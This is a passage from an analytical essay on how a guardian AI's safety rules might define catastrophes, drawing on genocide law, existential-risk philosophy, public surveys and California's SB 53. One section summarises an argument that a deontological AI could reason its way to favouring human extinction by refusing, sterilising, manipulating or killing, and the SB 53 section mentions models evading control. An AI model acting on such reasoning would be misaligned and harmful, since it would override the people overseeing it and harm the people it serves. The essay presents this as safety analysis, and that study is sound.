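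The committee first voted to keep political groups in the definition, with 29 members in favour. The United States had been the main supporter of including them, but it asked for a new vote because many states would not join a treaty that did so. The committee then removed them by 22 votes to 6, with 12 abstentions. According to the United Nations record, the US delegate, Ernest Gross, later said his government had given way to win unanimous approval.

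The sides were almost reversed on cultural genocide, meaning deliberate acts to destroy a group's language, religion or culture. The Soviet bloc wanted to forbid it, as did Pakistan, whose delegate argued that killing was only a means to destroying a culture. France and Britain wanted it excluded, according to the United Nations record. A Danish delegate said that putting gas chambers and the closing of libraries in one treaty showed no sense of proportion. Brazil and others worried that minorities could use the clause to resist ordinary assimilation. The committee rejected it by 25 votes to 16, though the treaty's ban on transferring children comes from the same idea.

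These were respectable arguments, but governments also had self-interested reasons. Engelsberg Ideas' *The Genocide Convention and its discontents* says that British delegates feared prosecutions of colonial administrators and that Americans worried about the treatment of African Americans. The Soviet Union had shot several hundred thousand supposed political enemies in 1937 and 1938 alone.

A defender of catastrophe-only rules could say that the process worked, because governments removed the disputed items and kept the core they all accepted. Nobody proposed to leave out racial groups, so the shared condemnation did limit the drafters. But when governments seek unanimity, each one can bargain away the prohibition most likely to apply to itself. The people those governments might kill for their politics had no vote. If states negotiated a guardian's safety specification in the same way,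 it would probably be weakest where the states themselves are most dangerous.

### Intent and the Cambodian killings

Under Article II, a killing is genocide only if the killers intend to destroy the group, however many people die. The words "as such" mean that they target people because they belong to the group. Suppose an army kills 5,000 members of a minority while capturing a town. This is genocide if its commanders intended to eliminate the minority, even if their motive was fear or a desire for its land. If they wanted only the town, the killings may be a war crime but are not genocide.

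The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, killed between 1.5 and 2 million people through execution, starvation and overwork. It singled out former officials, teachers, city dwellers and suspected traitors in its own ranks. Most of the victims and most of the killers were ethnic Khmer.

In 2018 a UN-backed court found surviving Khmer Rouge leaders guilty of genocide, but only against two minorities, the Vietnamese and the Muslim Cham. About 20,000 Vietnamese and perhaps 100,000 Cham had died. The court never charged anyone with genocide against the Khmer, who made up well over a million of the dead. Some scholars argue that the Khmer are a national group and that the regime set out to destroy part of it. But the regime killed its Khmer victims as class enemies and thought it was purifying the Khmer nation. On that reading, the largest part of one of the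 twentieth century's worst mass killings falls outside the definition of genocide.

The court did convict the leaders of crimes against humanity, which cover widespread or systematic attacks on any civilian population. Killing political and social classes is therefore still illegal, even though the Genocide Convention excludes them. A guardian that forbids only genocide would have no rule against these killings. Its designers could add crimes against humanity, but these also include imprisonment, deportation and persecution, on which governments are far more divided. Martin notes that states are only now developing a convention on crimes against humanity.

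### Where the cases stand in late 2026

In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six on 19 November 2026 that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, during military operations in 2017. The Court had never before found that a state committed genocide. It accepted that Myanmar's forces had killed about 10,000 Rohingya and rejected the defence that the forces were fighting insurgents, according to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026). Myanmar called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment", according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026).

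Nobody in the case defended genocide, and the six dissenting judges did not dispute that Myanmar's forces had committed grave abuses. The judges also agreed on the test for intent. When a court infers intent from conduct, the intent to destroy the group must be the only reasonable inference from the evidence. Klamberg (2026) explains in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that the intent to destroy need not be the only intent, because an army can want both to drive people out and to destroy them.

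The majority inferred this intent from evidence including discriminatory laws, hate speech, sexual violence, attacks on children, and the burning of Rohingya villages followed by the resettlement of other people on the land. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* reports that the dissenters thought forced displacement or collective punishment could each reasonably explain what happened. In *Gambia v. Myanmar*, Cohen and Shany (2026) object that the Court's approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity.

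The international lawyer Marko Milanovic, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), attributes the split mainly to how flexibly each side read the evidence. In a follow-up, EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), he considers the majority's approach legitimate on the whole and adds that "normative, even ideological priors" inevitably affect every judge. If he is right, the definition leaves considerable discretion to whoever applies it, even though it has stood since 1948 and the judges agree on the test.

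Other disputes are unresolved or ended before any ruling on genocide:

- South Africa sued Israel in December 2023 over its conduct in Gaza. Israel denies committing genocide. The Court has issued three binding interim orders, which South Africa says Israel has not obeyed, but no final ruling, according to Xinhua's *South Africa submits dossier to ICJ over Israel's non-compliance with provisional measures* (2026). South Africa's next written argument is due in November 2027 and Israel's in May 2029, as allAfrica's *Israel Has Until 2029 to Answer South Africa's Genocide Case* (2026) reports.
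- Nicaragua accuses Germany of "facilitating genocide" in Gaza by supporting Israel. In September 2026 Germany asked the Court to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction, according to AFP's *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026).
- Ukraine sued Russia in 2022, accusing it of inventing claims of genocide in eastern Ukraine to justify its invasion. In 2024 the Court agreed to decide whether Ukraine had committed genocide there, but not whether the invasion itself broke the convention.
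- Sudan accused the United Arab Emirates of complicity in genocide in Darfur. The Court removed the case from its list in 2025 because the Emirates had joined the convention on the condition that the Court could not hear such disputes.

Martin reports that before the Myanmar judgment, the US ambassador to the UN publicly warned the Court against lowering the threshold for proving genocide, because others could use a weaker standard against the United States and its allies. Many lawyers worry instead that the high standard makes genocide almost impossible to prove. Both sides condemn the crime but disagree about whether a false accusation or a missed genocide is the worse mistake.

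### Preventing genocide inside a state

Article I of the convention obliges its parties to prevent genocide as well as punish it. In 2007 the Court found that Serbia had broken this duty by failing to try to stop the massacre at Srebrenica in 1995, when Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys. It said that the duty begins when a state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. The state must then use whatever means it reasonably can, and states with more influence over the killers must do more.

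The "serious risk" that triggers the duty to prevent has no numerical threshold. It is a much lower bar than the conclusive proof the Court requires before it finds that a state committed genocide. The lower bar is reasonable because people who wait for proof will usually act too late. But the Court added that states may prevent genocide only by lawful means. The UN Charter generally forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, so the duty to prevent gives no state a right to invade another.

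After the genocide in Rwanda in 1994, where UN peacekeepers failed to stop the killing of some 800,000 people, many governments wanted a clearer commitment. In 2005 a UN summit adopted a principle called the responsibility to protect. Each state accepted that it must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and the others agreed to help it. If a state was "manifestly failing" to protect its population and peaceful means were inadequate, the others said they were prepared to act together through the Security Council. They would decide case by case whether to act, and any of the five permanent members can veto the use of force.

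Libya became the main test. In February 2011 an uprising began against its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, who used the army to suppress it. By mid-March his forces were approaching Benghazi, a city of more than half a million people, and he threatened to show no mercy to those who resisted. On 17 March the Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out a foreign occupation. Ten members voted in favour, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. The Council had described the attacks on civilians as possible crimes against humanity, not genocide.

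Aircraft from NATO and allied countries stopped the advance on Benghazi and kept bombing for seven months, until rebels captured and killed Gaddafi. Supporters say that the intervention prevented a massacre and that protecting civilians was impossible while Gaddafi's forces were attacking them. Russia and China accused NATO of turning permission to protect civilians into a campaign to change the government, and in October they vetoed a resolution condemning the Syrian government's violence against protesters. Brazil proposed that the Council set stricter limits on the use of force and supervise it more closely. A second civil war began in 2014 and left Libya divided between rival governments.

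In 2016 a British parliamentary committee concluded that ministers had overestimated the threat to civilians. The committee may be right, but nobody can observe what Gaddafi's army would have done in Benghazi. Both the abstaining governments and the supporters had accepted the responsibility to protect in 2005, when the summit adopted it by consensus. They disagreed about how likely a massacre was, what bombing would lead to, and how far outsiders could go once they had permission to act.

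### A guardian that prevents genocide

Suppose an army fighting an insurgency asks an AI system to plan the removal of everyone from 300 villages, all inhabited by one minority. A rule that forbids only genocide would prohibit the plan if the army wants to destroy the minority, but permit it if the army wants to separate civilians from the insurgents. A guardian would see the same maps and lorry schedules in either case.

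The International Court of Justice had seven years to consider the Rohingya case, heard witnesses in January 2026, and still divided nine to six on intent. The guardian would have to decide before the lorries left. If its designers required near-certainty about the army's intent, it would rarely act in time. If they required only a serious risk, it would sometimes block operations that had nothing to do with genocide. Unanimous condemnation of genocide does not determine how many wrongful interventions they should accept to prevent one.

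Milanovic explains in his second follow-up for EJIL: Talk! that even a strike the laws of war permit can be a genocidal act if the attacker intends to destroy a protected group. The guardian AI therefore could not clear an army of genocide just by checking that each target was lawful.

A guardian would also need a list of protected groups, or a way to recognise them. Myanmar's government has long refused to recognise the Rohingya as a distinct ethnic group, so a guardian that relied on official categories might miss them. Hutu and Tutsi in Rwanda shared a language and mostly the same religion, which led the international tribunal for Rwanda to reason in 1998 that the convention protects any "stable and permanent" group. This reading is humane but broader than the four categories in the text. A guardian would need similar freedom to interpret its list, or its designers would have to extend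 it. The list would cover political parties if they followed the 1946 resolution instead of the 1948 convention, which leaves them out.

Blocking an army's plan on its own territory is an intervention in that state. The rules could require the guardian to wait for the Security Council to authorize it, but then a government that has a veto, or a close ally with one, could shield its army. Or the rules could let the guardian act alone, which would give it a power that governments did not give one another in 2005. Ukraine's case is a warning about the second choice, because a state can use a false claim of genocide as an excuse to attack, and a guardian that trusted the claim might help the aggressor.

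### Counting deaths instead

One alternative to the legal definition is to count deaths. If the guardian must prevent any deliberate killing of more than 10,000 people, it doesn't need to know whether the killers intend to destroy a group or which groups the law protects. The rule would have covered the Khmer Rouge's Khmer victims. California's definition of catastrophic risk also uses a numerical threshold. Engineers can test for a number of deaths more easily than for intent.

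This avoids the hardest question about intent, but the guardian would then miss cases that the convention covers:

| Event | Genocide under the convention? | Over 10,000 deaths? |
|---|---|---|
| Khmer Rouge killings of ethnic Khmer | Arguably not | Yes, over a million |
| Killings of Rohingya in 2017 | Yes, by nine votes to six | Uncertain, since the estimate is about 10,000 |
| Srebrenica massacre | Yes | No, about 8,000 |
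| Killing all 300 members of an isolated people (invented) | Yes, if the killers intend to destroy the group | No |
| Taking all of a people's children in order to destroy it (invented) | Yes, if it is one of the four protected kinds | No deaths |

Authors could lower the threshold to 100 deaths to protect the isolated people, but the guardian would have to intervene in almost every war. They could use a percentage of the group instead, but then they would again have to decide what counts as a group.

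The word "deliberate" also brings back part of the problem. An army that kills 20,000 invading soldiers kills them deliberately, and most people think it has a right to. To leave that army alone, the rule needs an exception for lawful killing, which requires a judgment about who the aggressor is. If the rule drops the word and counts all deaths that someone causes, the guardian might have to overrule a finance ministry whose hospital cuts will lead to 10,000 extra deaths. A blockade that causes a famine falls between these cases.

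An international commission considered a similar approach in 2001, when it first proposed the responsibility to protect. The commission would have allowed intervention to prevent large-scale loss of life, "with genocidal intent or not". But it declined to say how many deaths counted as large-scale, and in 2005 governments chose the four named crimes instead.

Counting only deaths also means siding with the lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht against Lemkin in an old argument. At the time of the Nuremberg trials, Lauterpacht wanted the law to protect people as individuals and feared that the idea of genocide would emphasise the differences between groups. In his view, 300 murders are equally terrible whoever the victims are. Lemkin thought that destroying a people was a distinct wrong, beyond the deaths of its members. On Lemkin's view, killing the last 300 speakers of a language also destroys something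 that the survivors of other massacres can still rebuild, and a guardian that only counts deaths cannot take that loss into account.

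## Human extinction and existential catastrophe

Lemkin thought that destroying a people was a wrong beyond the deaths of its members. The British philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar argument about humanity as a whole in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the greater difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild, and the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years.

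No government wants human extinction, so it seems the least controversial outcome to forbid. But people disagree widely about the value of the future that extinction would prevent, and if Parfit was right, losing that future is most of the harm. Researchers in this field usually use the broader concept of existential catastrophe, which they define in several ways.

### From extinction to lost potential

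The simplest definition of existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) raises two objections to it. First, humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only early extinction can be a catastrophe. Second, if people evolved into a new species that lived just as well, the end of *Homo sapiens* would not be a disaster in itself. She revises the definition to "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", where "sentient" means able to feel.

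Greaves considers even this too narrow, because it omits outcomes that might be about as bad. For example, a dictatorship might rule the whole world forever, or the survivors of a nuclear war might never rebuild.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) covers these cases by adding a second kind of catastrophe, the permanent and drastic destruction of intelligent life's "potential for desirable future development". Bostrom includes any future in which humanity never reaches technological maturity, meaning close to the highest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a shorter version in *The Precipice* (2020), "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

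"Potential" is hard to define. Greaves concludes that it should mean expected value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probabilities. If it meant the best future that is still possible, almost nothing would destroy it. She imagines a world dictatorship that has a 1% chance of falling. Most people would call the takeover a catastrophe, even though the best possible future is still possible.

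Let V be the expected value of the future as things stand, V_C its expected value if event C happens, and V_X its expected value if humanity immediately and painlessly dies out. C is an existential catastrophe if

V − V_C > α(V − V_X)

where α is a large fraction. The formula has the same shape as Marklund and colleagues' definition of catastrophic performance, with extinction as the low point.

Suppose the future is worth 100 units as things stand, 20 under a permanent dictatorship and 0 if everyone dies. A takeover with a 1% chance of being overthrown leaves 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 100 = 20.8 units, a loss of about 79%. Greaves suggests setting the threshold α at 90% but says that 50% would also be reasonable. The takeover counts as a catastrophe at 50% but not at 90%, so whoever writes a safety specification could decide whether a guardian stops dictators by choosing between two values that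 Greaves considers reasonable.

The formula also assumes that extinction would be very bad, as Greaves acknowledges. If someone expects the future to contain more misery than happiness, V is lower than V_X and the right-hand side is negative. Even an event that changes nothing would then count as a catastrophe, so someone with this view needs a different benchmark.

A definition of catastrophe also has to specify what "if C happens" means. In another of Greaves's examples, a dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent, and the public still hopes to overthrow it. If the public discovers this, its estimate of the future's value falls sharply. A definition based on how far the news lowers that estimate would class the discovery as a catastrophe, and a guardian enforcing it would silence the journalists who exposed the regime. Greaves prefers to count only the value that an event causes the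 world to lose, which makes the takeover the catastrophe.

### Three futures

These definitions agree about some futures and disagree about others. Consider three:

- **Everyone dies.** An engineered virus kills every human being next year.
- **Comfortable stagnation.** A billion people at a time live healthy, peaceful lives for the next billion years. Their technology never gets much better than today's.
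- **Gradual replacement.** Over 300 years, some parents alter their children's genes and others raise digital children who live in computers. Nobody is killed, but eventually no biological humans remain.

| Definition | Everyone dies | Comfortable stagnation | Gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of *Homo sapiens* | Catastrophe | No | Catastrophe |
| Early end of intelligent, sentient life | Catastrophe | Probably not | No, if the descendants can feel |
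| Bostrom's loss of potential | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Not in itself, and preventing it forever may be one |
| Ord's loss of potential | Catastrophe | Catastrophe if people can no longer change course | Not in itself |
| Loss of expected value | Catastrophe, if the future is worth having | Depends on the value of extra lives | Depends on how good the descendants' lives are |

Only the first column is nearly uniform. The definitions differ on stagnation because of how many people might otherwise live. Bostrom estimates that a billion people living on Earth for a billion years would total about 10¹⁶ lives. If civilisation spread through space and ran minds on computers, he estimates 10⁵² or more. By that count, the comfortable billion years on Earth contain one life for every 10³⁶ that might have existed, and stagnation is almost as bad as extinction. Someone who cares about how well people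 live, but sees no duty to create more of them, may think little has been lost.

*Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, a forum post, suggests that most of the loss from stagnation comes from early extinction, because a civilisation that never leaves Earth dies with it, much sooner than it had to. This makes stagnation a catastrophe even on the narrower definition, if "premature" means earlier than physically necessary. But few people would call extinction premature after a billion comfortable years.

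Replacement is even harder to address in a safety specification. Bostrom writes that permanently ruling out such a transformation of human nature "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". A guardian that protected *Homo sapiens* from replacement might therefore cause a catastrophe that a guardian built on Bostrom's definition would have to prevent. Under Greaves's version, the verdict on replacement depends on whether the digital descendants have feelings, which nobody knows how to test. She adds that even a takeover by machines without feelings need not be a catastrophe if they go on to create many beings with good lives.

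### Whose idea of potential?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object that these definitions present one group's values as if they were humanity's. They published *Democratising Risk* (2021) while working at research centres in Oxford and Cambridge that study such risks, and revised it as a book chapter in 2024. They trace the standard definitions to three beliefs:

- Total utilitarianism holds that people should maximise the sum of well-being, partly by bringing more happy people into existence.
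- Transhumanism sees value in moving beyond the present human form.
- Strong longtermism holds that, in some situations at least, people should choose whatever is best for the very long-run future.

Cremer and Kemp's best example resembles the stagnation case. Under Bostrom's definition, existential catastrophes include both a nuclear war that wipes out humanity and a billion years of sustainable, equitable life without major technological progress. They think most people would reject that comparison, and they are probably right. Some people who share the field's concerns agree. *Existential risk is badly named*, another forum post, argues that grouping stagnation with extinction weakens the case for preventing extinction, because most people do not hold the moral theories that make stagnation so terrible.

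Cremer and Kemp's evidence about what people believe is weaker. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, but philosophers' views are a poor guide to the public's. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of them men. That survey only describes people who joined the association, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many others would accept its ideas.

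Bostrom's paper contains a partial reply. He counts every early extinction as an existential catastrophe but says it is "not part of the definition" that the event must be bad all things considered. An antinatalist, who thinks it wrong to have children, could therefore agree that extinction is an existential catastrophe and still welcome it. This reply works for extinction but not for the rest of the definition, which requires someone to decide which future development is "desirable".

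A defender can also say that expected value need not mean utilitarian value, so anyone can put their own values into the formula. Greaves allows losses other than lost well-being to count, and she cites philosophers who think extinction terrible for different reasons, including one who draws on Thomas Aquinas. This answer works well for researchers, who can each run their own calculation, but a guardian AI has only one formula, so somebody's values have to go into it.

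Cremer and Kemp propose separating the study of how humanity might die out from the ethics of whether that would be bad. Greaves doubts that a value-free definition would serve the field well, since the only one available is extinction, which leaves out permanent dictatorship. Researchers can follow Cremer and Kemp's advice and study the causes of extinction while the ethical argument continues, but people who write rules for a guardian AI cannot put off the ethics, because forbidding an outcome is a moral decision.

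The choice also affects how much a guardian may sacrifice. Bostrom calculates from his lowest estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. He offers this as a guide to charitable priorities and says there are other moral aims. But a guardian that took the figure literally could justify almost any measure against almost any risk.

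### What the public thinks

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about public opinion in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. When they asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, 78% said yes. They then asked larger groups to rank the outcomes in a version of Parfit's comparison: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. People who ranked these in the expected order then said whether the step from nobody to 80% or the step from 80% to everybody was worse. Those who chose the second step saw extinction as uniquely bad.

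Few did, unless the researchers changed the description. One version reminded people to consider the long-term consequences. Another said that any survivors' descendants would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness.

| Group | Plain description | Reminder of the long term | Wonderful future |
|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| American public | 19% | 39% | 67% |
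| Oxford students | 37% | Not asked | 77% |
| People devoted to reducing existential risk | 86% | Not asked | 95% |

The last group was small, with 28 people answering the plain version and 37 the other. Still, the very large gap between them and the public supports Cremer and Kemp's charge that the field's values are unusual. The public groups' answers also changed a lot when they read a few extra sentences. The Future of Life Institute's *The psychology of existential risk* (2019) concludes that lay views on the matter may be relatively unstable, partly because most people have thought little about it. It suggests that people might come closer to Parfit's view if they reflected more. That may be true, but the description of a wonderful future tells people that the future will be good, as well as prompting them to reflect.

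The researchers tried two more versions to find out why so few people saw extinction as uniquely bad. The share of British participants who did rose from 23% to 47% when the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them, and to 44% when the victims were zebras. The American figures rose too, though the increase in the sterility version was small enough to be chance. Apparently people faced with billions of human deaths think mainly about the victims and much less about the lost future.

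In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked about extinction within the next 100 years. They included people in China and let respondents answer "neither good nor bad".

| Survey | People | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | 185 | 69% | 25% | 6% |
| China, 2023 | 143 | 70% | 21% | 9% |
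| United States, 2024 | 251 | 66% | 27% | 7% |

Two-thirds is a clear majority but well short of "nearly everyone". The samples were small and online, and neither set of surveys sampled the public in Africa, India or Latin America. The question was also about whether extinction would be bad, while a guardian's rules depend on whether people would forbid causing it. A person can think that the end of humanity would be neither good nor bad and still believe that nobody may murder eight billion people. That probably explains some of the "neither" answers but not all, since most respondents had a violent, painful catastrophe in mind.

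The 2024 group also ranked extinction sixth of eight public priorities, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China, although people put the actual risk at only 5% and 15%. In a separate experiment with 1,000 Americans, the median was 20%, but it fell to 9.5% among those who had first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million. These answers concern priorities, so they don't establish when a guardian should intervene. But anyone who wants the public to choose the probability that triggers a guardian can expect the answer to depend heavily on how they ask.

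### People who would accept extinction

Some philosophers agree with the 6% to 9% who called extinction good. The best known is David Benatar, a South African antinatalist. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that pain is bad for the person who feels it, while the absence of pleasure is not bad if nobody exists to miss it. Creating a person therefore imposes a serious harm that could have been avoided without depriving anyone. He also thinks most lives are much worse than people believe. He concludes that humanity should die out, preferably soon. His second argument is based on the suffering that humans inflict on one another and on animals.

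Benatar wants people to stop having children but does not defend killing anyone. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, founded in 1991, takes the same approach for the sake of the natural world. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions the movement in describing an imagined future where the wish to destroy humanity becomes common. The possible motives it lists include revenge for past atrocities, pity for human suffering and the feeling of power. Someone who acted on these motives might kill people, so a guardian AI would have to treat that person very differently from a couple who decide not to have children.

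Other philosophers do not hope for extinction but think it would not be wrong if everyone freely chose it. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reached this conclusion in 2017 from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. People who never exist cannot reject anything, so if everyone alive agreed to have no more children, it is hard to say who would have a complaint.

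A third group would welcome replacement by AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec called such machines "the children of our minds", as Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* recounts. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, considers succession by AI inevitable and says people should not resist it. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* essay about Google co-founder Larry Page, who argued that restraining the rise of digital minds would be wrong. The essay calls this a niche position with influential believers.

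The case for letting AI replace humanity deserves a fair hearing. If thought, feeling and achievement are what matter about people, it seems arbitrary to insist that only biological humans may have them, and parents do not usually mind if their children surpass them. Bostrom and Greaves accept much of this reasoning when they define humanity broadly. Most people object that nobody asked them. Dan Faggella organised a symposium in New York on building a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. According to *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, he told a guest who wanted AI to remain a tool that they were probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with that view.

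The majority that condemns human extinction today may not last. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* examines why successionist views might spread whether or not they are true. Anyone who bases a rule on what nearly everyone condemns now should consider what happens to the rule if opinion changes, particularly if AI systems help to change it.

### A moral AI that favours extinction

An AI that follows ordinary moral principles might also come to favour extinction. William D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, examines deontology, the family of theories that judge acts by duties and prohibitions rather than by their overall results. It seems a natural choice for a safe AI because it puts such weight on not harming people. D'Alessandro argues that this same feature can make it dangerous:

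1. Many deontologists hold that the reasons against causing harm are much stronger than the reasons for providing a benefit of the same size.
2. Anyone who creates a person causes all the pain in that person's life as well as all the pleasure.
3. In a typical life, the pleasure does not vastly exceed the pain.
4. So it is wrong to create people.

Suppose the AI counts harms five times as much as benefits, and a life contains 60 units of pleasure and 20 of pain. Most people would call that a good life, but the AI would weigh the pain at 100 and conclude that nobody should have created the life. Unlike Benatar's argument, this one does not require most lives to be bad.

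An AI that believed this might simply refuse to help with fertility treatment, or switch itself off. Most deontologists think that each agent is responsible for its own conduct and should not break a rule to stop others from breaking it. D'Alessandro replies that the AI may worry about its own future conduct. If it expects people to use it to settle other galaxies, it will also expect to help create perhaps 10²³ people, each of whom will suffer. Some philosophers hold that an agent should commit a smaller wrong now to avoid committing a much larger one later. On that view, the AI could decide to kill the ten billion or so people who would use it this way. If it accepted stricter limits, it might instead sterilise people painlessly or persuade them to stop having children.

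The argument depends on several disputed steps, and D'Alessandro does not claim that deontologists must endorse human extinction. People who found that their favourite theory implied humanity should end would usually take this as evidence against the theory. An AI might not have the common sense, or face the social pressure, that makes people reconsider.

This gives the catastrophe-only rule some support. D'Alessandro thinks designers should choose safety over morality when the two conflict over the most extreme harms, partly because extinction is irreversible and nobody can be certain which moral theory is right. He also cites the philosopher Bernard Williams, who imagined wise and fair-minded aliens concluding that the universe would be better without humans. Williams thought people would be right to resist, out of something like loyalty to their own kind. A short rule against extinction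 could protect people if a guardian AI, or anyone else, reached the same conclusion as the aliens.

D'Alessandro warns that an absolute prohibition is hard to add to a system that acts under uncertainty. An AI that may take no risk cannot act, and one with a fixed risk limit may have no option that falls within it, as when a guardian AI must choose between nuclear deterrence and disarmament. If the AI must cause either a thousand deaths or extinction, it must treat extinction as worse, but a bare list of prohibitions does not rank the outcomes it forbids.

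### Who counts as reasonable

Rawls's consensus includes only reasonable doctrines, and the rules' authors might use that limit to exclude the dissenters. But if they called a view unreasonable because it welcomes extinction, they would be judging the question they wanted to avoid. Rawls's own test is about conduct, since he holds that reasonable people do not force their deepest beliefs on others.

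By that test, a couple who decide against children because they agree with Benatar are reasonable, and so is a philosopher who recommends the same choice to everyone. Someone who releases a sterilising virus is unreasonable, as is an engineer who hands the world to an AI successor without asking anyone. The test can exclude the last two without settling whether life is worth living or whether digital minds are better than human ones.

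The limit therefore works better than one might fear, but it changes the rule from forbidding an outcome, extinction, to forbidding an act, killing everyone. Peaceful antinatalists are reasonable and do not condemn extinction, but it is still defensible to claim that every reasonable person condemns killing everyone, because killing people who have not agreed to die is about the clearest case of forcing a view on others.

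Rule writers still have to judge where force begins. Suppose an AI persuades a third of a country's adults not to have children. A guardian that stopped it would be suppressing a moral view if the AI's arguments were honest, but if the AI manipulated people, a guardian that did nothing would be letting it take the decision away from them. D'Alessandro doubts that anyone can distinguish honest argument from manipulation well when an AI has superhuman skill and detailed knowledge of its audience. He also describes an AI that legally buys up much of what people need to live and will not sell it at prices families can afford, so people stop having children even though nobody is killed or threatened.

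The rules could let the guardian itself judge what is reasonable, but this seems worse. D'Alessandro points out that an AI certain of its own principles might dismiss human objections as irrational and then conclude that nobody had reasonably rejected extinction.

### What "do not kill everyone" leaves out

"Don't kill everyone" was the weakest requirement in Dalrymple's chain, and it comes closer to neutrality than any other proposed rule. Benatar can accept it, as can a Catholic, a utilitarian who expects a good future, and a successionist willing to wait for people's consent. The exceptions are people who would kill everyone for a cause, and Rawls's test excludes them because of what they would do to others.

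The rule still needs to specify how probable a catastrophe must be before it applies, and how to assign responsibility for disasters that an AI company, its customers and a careless regulator might each contribute to unintentionally.

Read literally, a rule against killing everyone protects very little. It permits a worldwide dictatorship that kills some people and rules the rest. It also permits a virus that makes everyone sterile, which kills nobody but ends humanity within about a century. Comfortable stagnation and gradual replacement are allowed too. Many people would be glad of that, but parents who want human grandchildren and transhumanists who want their descendants to be more than human would both need some other protection.

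The largest gap is in the size threshold, because the rule forbids only killing everyone in the world. A virus that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million survivors and would not break the rule. In Parfit's view, the rule would still have prevented the worst part of the harm. But among British and American respondents who ranked no deaths, 80% deaths and extinction in the expected order, about four in five thought the step from no deaths to 80% was worse than the step from 80% to extinction, and the rule does not forbid that first step.

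Rule writers can set the threshold lower than the death of everyone, and almost anyone would want them to. Bostrom, writing later about a different kind of disaster, set it at the death of 15% of the world's population. But somebody has to choose a lower figure, such as 15%, 1% or a million deaths, while everyone can agree on what "everyone" means.

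## California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Unlike the treaties on biological weapons and genocide, it uses numbers to define catastrophic risk, including a threshold of harm to more than 50 people.

The law's main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a plan, called a frontier AI framework, for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The definition determines which dangers the plan must cover. The law neither bans catastrophes nor creates a guardian, but someone writing a guardian's safety specification could easily borrow the definition, because it already reads like a catastrophe-only rule.

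### The wording

Under the law, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to either of two results:

- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

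- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Deaths and serious injuries count toward the same total, so an attack that kills one person and seriously injures 50 exceeds the threshold. Property damage is counted separately. An attack that kills exactly 50 people and destroys exactly $1 billion of property falls outside the definition because neither figure is high enough on its own. Falls in share prices don't count. If hackers destroy $700 million of equipment and the owner's shares lose $5 billion in value, only the $700 million is included.

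California's definition requires a risk to be "foreseeable and material" but sets no numerical threshold for probability. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of 10,000 deaths may seem material to an epidemiologist but remote to a company's lawyer.

The phrase "materially contribute" in the attribution rule leaves similar room for argument. Suppose a terrorist group spends two years making a nerve agent and an AI model saves it three weeks. The company could argue that the group would have succeeded anyway. The state's lawyers could answer that the police would have caught the group during those three weeks.

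The definition also excludes information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A model that repeats a paragraph from a chemistry textbook therefore creates no catastrophic risk in the legal sense. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when a model collects steps from forty published papers, corrects the mistakes and puts the steps in order, because every fact was public but nobody had published them in that form.

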